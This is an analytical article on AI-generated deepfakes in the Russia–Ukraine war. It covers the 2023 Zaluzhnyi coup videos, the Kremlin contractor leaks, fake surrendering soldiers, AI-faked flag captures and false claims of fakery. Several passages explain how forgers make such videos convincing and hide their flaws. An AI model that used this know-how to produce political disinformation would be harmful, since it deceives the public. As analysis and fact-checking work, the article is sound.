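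The match in theme is weaker evidence than it looks, because the quarrel was all over the Ukrainian news in early November 2023 and a prankster could have picked it up there. The claim that Zelensky intended to fire the general was also a widespread rumor, and it later came true. A paid commenter, an opposition politician or a worried soldier could have posted it, and the wording alone would not show which.

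Another leak covers the contractor that did much of this work, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company run by Ilya Gambashidze. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) reports that Kiriyenko attended several project meetings with Gambashidze. The agency claimed to have produced 4,641 videos in the first four months of 2024. It also kept a "Register of Fakes and Doppelgangers", which listed 73 cases in which it had created disinformation.

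UNN's *Kremlin uses Zelensky's conflicts to split Ukraine* describes plans in the agency's files to leak invented military talks about Zaluzhnyi's possible resignation and Zelensky's lack of authority among officers. A campaign called "Who are you for?" set the two men against each other in infographics, memes and cartoons. The agency also forged an order in the name of Zaluzhnyi's successor, Oleksandr Syrskyi. Neither article mentions the November deepfakes. The register of fakes would be an obvious place to look for them, but the articles give only a few examples of what the leaked files contain, so the omission is weak evidence that the agency wasn't involved.

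### Fakes that start as jokes

The main alternative is that pranksters or freelancers made the videos, and that channels aligned with the Russian state then spread them as news. This has happened with at least one other fake video of Zaluzhnyi. In August 2024, after Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region, a video made with AI showed him announcing a plan to annex it. VoxCheck traced the video to a humorous Telegram channel. Pro-Kremlin outlets then presented it as a real statement, according to Detector Media's *Zaluzhnyi allegedly announced a plan to annex the Kursk region to Ukraine*.

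The birthday fake of November 2023 spread in a similar way when some pro-Kremlin channels removed Radio Truha's handle from the video and reposted it. If the makers and reposters had been following the same plan, the makers would have had little reason to include the handle.

The later episodes also look more like trolling than an attempt to start a mutiny. Three days later, the makers announced that the coup's leader had accidentally killed himself with a grenade, which they would hardly have done if they wanted soldiers to keep believing in the coup.

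Ukrainians have also made such deepfakes. On 23 January 2025 the Ukrainian Telegram channel BAZA posted one of Donald Trump crudely warning Putin about the deaths of Saddam Hussein, Nicolae Ceaușescu and Muammar Gaddafi. EBU Spotlight's *Video of Trump threatening Putin is deepfake* reports that BAZA first added a Russian dub and the logo of the state television channel Russia-1, as if the clip had aired there, then posted a clean version "so that people don't think it is a deepfake". BAZA's followers knew the video was a joke, since its website sells custom deepfakes, but the Ukrainian news outlet ZN.UA shared it as real and had to apologize. VOA's *Trump's 'make peace or die' message to Putin is deepfake* reports that on 27 January Andrey Isayev, a member of Russia's parliament, complained on Russia-1 about Trump's rudeness.

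Anyone judging the Trump video by its branding would have blamed Russian state television. Although the video was a joke, BAZA's team said it had wanted to "demoralize" the "most active Russians", almost exactly what Yusov accused Russia of doing to Ukrainians. No government is known to have asked for the video.

A humorous channel can also serve a state. Maldita's *Hahaganda* (2026) describes mockery as a long-standing Russian disinformation method and includes deepfakes of Zelensky among its examples. Radio Truha's description of itself therefore does not rule out Kremlin involvement, and would have been a convenient cover for it.

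The freelance explanation fits the evidence slightly better, mainly because of the farcical sequels and the handle on the birthday video. But a Kremlin contractor trying out a new tool on a disposable channel could have left the same traces. On Smith and colleagues' scale, there is a reasonable case that the Russian state encouraged such fakes, but the public evidence does not show that it ordered these.

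### Cases where investigators found the makers

Investigators have learned more about who made other deepfakes. In July 2024 Toronto Television, a Ukrainian YouTube channel, released a film about viral AI videos that discredited Ukrainian soldiers. The best-known series was about an invented recruit with Down syndrome whose comrades bully him. According to ITC.ua's summary of the findings, the journalists identified three Telegram channels behind the videos, two of them openly Russian and one posing as Ukrainian. They also named several participants, mostly press officers for the Russian-backed forces in Luhansk. The participants belonged to a group called Sapphire, which had operated since 2017 under a Russian officer, Alexander Sazonov. The woman who headed the group was a Ukrainian citizen whom Russian military intelligence had recruited.

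Bronovytska goes a little further, saying that Russian military intelligence controlled the production of such fakes. She writes that some showed soldiers talking about overthrowing the government. That theme is similar to the coup video's, but Radio Truha is not among the three channels in ITC.ua's account, which also does not connect Sapphire to the Zaluzhnyi fakes.

In 2026 reporters connected another fake to the Kremlin through an internal report by its contractor, the Social Design Agency. The fake was a video that imitated a news story by the broadcaster Al Arabiya and claimed that Zelensky had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* (2026) describes the agency's report. The report's metadata dated it to 9 June 2025, a few days after the video appeared, and it said that 19 "project contractors"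 had shared the story abroad. A contractor might take credit for somebody else's fake to impress a client, but the agency counted its own helpers, which makes that less likely. No comparable document about the Zaluzhnyi videos has become public.

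## Did the videos work, and how has Russian synthetic video changed since?

The video did not lead to a coup, but whoever made it may never have expected one. Smaller effects, such as soldiers trusting the president a little less, are harder to detect.

### Polls and expert judgments

A year-on-year comparison of opinion polls cannot isolate any smaller effects of one week of fake videos. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology surveyed Ukrainians from 29 November to 9 December 2023, starting three weeks after the coup video. In that survey, 62% said they trusted Zelensky, down from 84% a year earlier, and 88% trusted Zaluzhnyi. The counteroffensive also failed that year, there was a scandal over army procurement, and Zelensky argued publicly with Zaluzhnyi.

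Zelensky's approval fell again after the dismissal. The Kyiv Independent reports that polls soon after 8 February 2024 showed it down by 5%, to 65%. This is not good evidence that the fakes worked, because removing a very popular general would probably have cost Zelensky support anyway. Most of the fakes were three months old by then, and the newer one reached people alongside the real news. The drop was also small. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, sampling error could produce a difference of around four points. To find an effect of the videos, a pollster would have to compare people who had seen them with otherwise similar people who had not.

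Without that kind of data, writers on the subject have relied on judgment. Bronovytska says the coup video was more successful at creating "public confusion" than the 2022 deepfake of Zelensky surrendering, because it was much harder to recognize as fake. She bases this on the quality of the video and cites no survey or interviews showing that viewers were confused.

DFRLab concluded in July 2024 that AI-manipulated videos from the war had "yet to fool a broad audience". It had no audience data either. It relied on a review of notable cases up to 24 April 2024, and fakes that cause panic are more likely to appear in such a review than fakes that quietly change some minds. Still, a video that had fooled much of the army would have been hard to miss, so DFRLab's claim is the safer one. Both claims could be right, because the coup video may have confused more people than the 2022 one, which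 confused very few, without fooling a broad audience.

The leaked Kremlin documents are consistent with DFRLab's conclusion. According to the Kyiv Independent, they show frustration at the campaign's lack of success, because polls found that Ukrainians remained united and supported their leaders. This assessment at least refers to polling, and people running a propaganda campaign usually have reasons to exaggerate its success. But it covers the whole campaign, and nothing published shows that the coup video was part of it.

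Crude deepfakes sometimes deceive people. VOA reports that Andrey Isayev, a Russian member of parliament, took the Ukrainian-made video of Trump threatening Putin as real and responded on prime-time television, saying Trump should remember the fate of John F. Kennedy. This is unusually direct evidence of an effect, but it shows only that one politician believed a fake or found it useful to act as if he did.

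### From a hacked news site to a fake video call

The video that Bronovytska used for comparison appeared on 16 March 2022, three weeks into the invasion. Hackers put a deepfake of Zelensky on a Ukrainian news site and the same message on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. The fake president said he had resigned and fled Kyiv, and he told the army to surrender, according to DFRLab. His face and movements looked unnatural.

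The deepfake of Zelensky surrendering went badly for the hackers. Reuters described "widespread ridicule", and CNN reported that Facebook and YouTube removed copies the same day, according to press reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 198*. A Ukrainian government center had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might be preparing such a video, and Zelensky quickly recorded a denial. Even pro-Kremlin Telegram channels started calling the video a fake, while boasting that it had still persuaded some Ukrainian troops to surrender. DFRLab reports this boast but gives no evidence for it.

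The makers of the November 2023 fakes did not need to hack anything, and they chose a more believable story. It exaggerated a real quarrel, while the 2022 story that Zelensky had run away was contradicted by the videos he kept filming of himself in Kyiv. The picture was better too, but the story was probably the bigger improvement.

Another operation targeted far fewer people. Hackers used doctored footage of Petro Poroshenko, Ukraine's president before Zelensky, to hold a Zoom call with members of the International Legion, which recruits foreign volunteers. They got the legion members to agree with inflammatory comments about Zelensky, and a recording of the call leaked. A supposedly poor connection explained the flaws in the picture. DFRLab cites a Kyiv Independent investigation that found that Russian disinformation actors were behind the operation.

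This method has a clear advantage over a public video. The forger has to deceive only a few people for the length of one call, and the recording then contains things that real soldiers said, even if the Poroshenko on the call is later proved fake.

After the attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow on 22 March 2024, the Russian channel NTV broadcast a fake interview with Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, to a Russian audience. He appeared to say that Moscow was "having a lot of fun". BBC Verify found that someone had joined two genuine interviews and added an AI-generated voice.

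Bronovytska writes that fact-checkers exposed the video before Russia could use it as a pretext for a military response. That seems generous to the fact-checkers, since Russia was already fighting a full-scale war and pro-Kremlin sources had produced several other false stories linking Ukraine to the attack. The more important difference from 2022 was that NTV, which belongs to a state-controlled company, aired this fake itself, whereas the 2022 hackers had to break into a Ukrainian channel to get their message on screen.

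### Soldiers who do not exist

Forgers have kept impersonating Ukrainian officials, often badly. Detector Media describes a deepfake of the official Rostyslav Shurma in which his face was out of sync with the voice and Russian phrases kept slipping into the Ukrainian. Ukrinform's *Deepfake from Turkey* examines a video in which Andriy Yermak and Oleksandr Syrskyi supposedly discuss bribing the US senator Lindsey Graham to secure weapons. Both men speak Russian in voices nothing like their own, and the upper half of Yermak's face does not move. Some of the footage of Syrskyi came from real reports he had given a year earlier, overdubbed with new audio as Zaluzhnyi's holiday greeting had been.

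The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1134* says that in June 2025, Russian Telegram channels reportedly circulated deepfakes in which Deputy Prime Minister Olha Stefanishyna backed conscripting up to a million women. In its notice about the rumor, the Center for Countering Disinformation says the propagandists cited "anonymous sources", so the videos may have been a minor part of the rumor.

In August 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that pro-Kremlin Telegram channels had spread deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender and peace talks. The clips had about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Radio Truha's birthday video alone had more views than that after ten days in 2023, so these fakes did not reach a bigger audience despite nearly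 three years of better software. The article argues that such clips can do harm even if they don't fool everyone, because viewers may start to doubt the same politicians' real statements. This is plausible, but the article gives no evidence that it happened.

AI-generated videos of people who did not exist reached much bigger audiences. In early November 2025, the Center for Countering Disinformation warned about AI-generated TikTok videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering en masse near Pokrovsk, a city in the Donetsk region that Russia was trying to take. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Disinformation About Ukrainian Military Surrender* lists dozens of news reports on these and similar clips from that month.

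The German broadcaster DW's *Fact check* (2025) examined the best known of them. In it, a young man in uniform cries in the back of a military vehicle and says he is 23, is on his way to the front at Chasiv Yar and does not want to die. DW found the video in a dozen languages, and one post by a Hungarian account on X had at least 1.8 million views. The clip seems to have started on a since-deleted TikTok account that posted dozens of videos of weeping soldiers, the most popular of which had over 2.1 million views. Some carried the watermark of OpenAI's video generator, Sora.

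A fake video of a general is easy to check because he is well known. He has official accounts and can deny the video, and a reverse image search may find the speech that the forger used. A video of an invented soldier can't be checked in these ways, and the Ukrainian army cannot prove that no frightened 23-year-old was ever driven to Chasiv Yar. The supposed soldiers of the 117th Brigade named a unit, which could deny that they belonged to it, but the crying soldier in DW's example gives no name or unit.

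Fact-checkers therefore have to look for mistakes. DW noticed that the helmet fitted poorly and did not match standard Ukrainian equipment, and that Ukraine does not conscript men under 25. A facial recognition search also showed that the face belonged to Vladimir Ivanov, a Russian streamer. Other clips from the account used the face of Aleksei Gubanov, a streamer and critic of Putin who lives in New York. Gubanov told DW that someone had made them without his consent. He could disown those videos, but most viewers did not know who he was. A more careful forger could avoid these mistakes by using an invented face, accurate equipment and a soldier old enough to be conscripted.

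Debunking also achieves less against a video of a crying soldier. The Zaluzhnyi story was about a single alleged event, so it is over once people know the video is fake. The crying soldier is supposed to be one example of many. Ukraine does conscript men, some of them unwilling, so a viewer can accept that this clip is fake and still believe what it was meant to illustrate. A weeping private can make foreigners pity Ukrainians or doubt that they want to fight, but he lacks a commander's authority to order the army to march on Kyiv.

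Forgers can also impersonate a news organization instead of a politician. In 2026 Zelensky fired another popular figure, Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov, and people protested in the streets. *Russian disinformation tests its Ukraine election playbook* (Fornusek, 2026) describes a fabricated video with the logo of the Ukrainian news agency Unian. It cited a nonexistent Reuters article about a plot by Zelensky to assassinate Fedorov. The coup video had made nearly the same accusation, but through a fake of Zaluzhnyi, the supposed target.

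According to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026), NewsGuard counted at least 906 fake reports in the names of 163 real outlets between March 2023 and September 2026, and attributed them to three Kremlin-linked campaigns. Some used a clone of a reporter's voice. The full title of NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* gives the increase over the last year as 850%.

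### Fake flags over real towns

In the summer of 2026, Russian military units and bloggers began using AI to fake the capture of settlements. Analysts who map the front line look for footage of soldiers in a settlement and match the buildings to satellite images. Since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers had been sneaking into Ukrainian-held villages to raise a flag on camera, which could get them killed. With AI, someone can film the village from a distance, perhaps by drone, and add the soldier and the flag later.

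The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, counted at least 35 suspected cases from June to August. Commercial detection software flagged at least ten of them as altered, with high confidence, according to ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026). ISW thinks the true number is higher because the software misses alterations that a trained observer can see. The rest of the 35 depend largely on those observers' judgment, which makes the total less certain.

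The software linked the altered footage to Sora and to Seedance, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. Geolocation is normally one of the best ways to check war footage, but it does not expose these videos because the village is real, so analysts have to look at the soldier. In a video from 27 July, supposedly filmed outside Bilyi Kolodyaz in the Kharkiv region, the soldier is much too large and suddenly disappears. In another, the flag melts into a roof. The makers hide such errors by zooming, panning and cutting away quickly.

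ISW says Russian units may be using some of these videos to persuade their superiors that they have met deadlines, or to make exaggerated claims more credible to the public. One blogger credited the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade with capturing seven settlements more than ten kilometers ahead of the actual Russian front line. After the Bilyi Kolodyaz video, a Russian source claimed that the regional commander had dismissed the heads of the regiment and battalion involved.

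On 9 November 2026, the Financial Times reported that the Russian Defense Ministry had circulated footage of a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building in Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region. Field commanders had told Putin in October that they had taken the town. Ruslan Leviev, who heads the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, said that the edge of the flag attached to the pole abruptly changes, and that video compression cannot explain this. Nearly three weeks after Putin announced the capture, Ukrainian troops still held their lines there, according to NV's summary of the report, *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026).

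ISW describes these videos as a grassroots effort by some units and bloggers, but also calls their use part of a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. Both can be true if units make the fakes for their own reasons and the ministry then finds them useful. On 3 July, Putin greatly exaggerated Russian advances in Kostyantynivka at a staged meeting with several commanders. At least four videos from the town that were suspected or assessed to be fake appeared that day and the next. On 4 July, according to a Kremlin aide, Putin stressed the town's capture in a call with Trump. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show that anyone ordered the videos or that Trump saw them.

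### Calling real videos fake

Deepfakes also let people dismiss genuine recordings as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (PLOS ONE, 2023), Twomey, Ching, Aylett and colleagues analyzed the themes in 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war from the first seven months of 2022. Much of the misinformation they found came from people calling real media deepfakes. Some users believed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes.

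Someone who believes a deepfake has no reason to call it one, so the study's sample of tweets about deepfakes will contain many suspicious people and few who were fooled. The study is good evidence that false accusations of fakery were common in these discussions, but it cannot show whether they did more damage than the deepfakes did.

Russian channels have since accused Zelensky of faking visits to the front. On 12 December 2025 he recorded a message beside the damaged sign at the entrance to Kupiansk, a day after Ukraine announced that it had pushed Russian troops out of the city's northern districts. Telegram channels said he had filmed it in front of a green screen. Some added that the American film company Lucasfilm had staged it in Kyiv, according to StopFake's *Fake Zelensky visit near Kupyansk was green screen staging*. As proof they offered a video about the creation of a digital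 avatar of Zelensky, Detector Media reports. That video could at most show that such a fake was possible, and Detector Media says official sources confirmed the visit.

The green-screen accusation returned in August 2026, after Zelensky recorded an address by the sign at the entrance to Zaporizhzhia. A truck and a car seemed to appear from nowhere on the road behind him. *Грузовик из ниоткуда* (2026), on the Russian news site Life.ru, credited the theory to a Ukrainian outlet, Vremya.ua, and included a picture that Life.ru's editors had made in ChatGPT. Within two days, the Czech site První zprávy published the claim in *Zelenskij opět hraje, nahrál projev ve studiu* (2026), which linked to a Russian-language Telegram channel.

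Russian officials then took it up. The state news agency RIA Novosti said in *Минобороны прокомментировало фейковое видео Зеленского цитатой из "Брата-2"* (2026) that the "teleporting" cars pointed to a possible deepfake. The Defense Ministry mocked the video by quoting a Russian gangster film's line that strength lies in truth, and added: "Our heroes are real, our victories are genuine." ISW lists the ministry among the sources that posted suspected AI-altered flag videos that summer. On 1 September, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova accused Zelensky of deceiving Ukrainians with shameless green-screen fakes, Life.ru reported.

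The Lithuanian news site 15min checked the claim in *Zelenskiui vėl prikišo vaidybą ir narkotikus* and dismissed it as repeated propaganda. The cars are weak evidence in any case, because cutting a few seconds from an address makes the traffic in the background jump. Common editing software can smooth the speaker's face and body across the cut, so that only the traffic appears to jump. The unedited recording would show whether that happened here.

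Green screens are also much older than deepfakes, so Zakharova could have made the same accusation without AI. Deepfakes make the accusation more plausible, because viewers now know that software can make a president appear to be anywhere. Ukrainian officials could exploit that too, by dismissing a real but embarrassing recording as a Russian fake.
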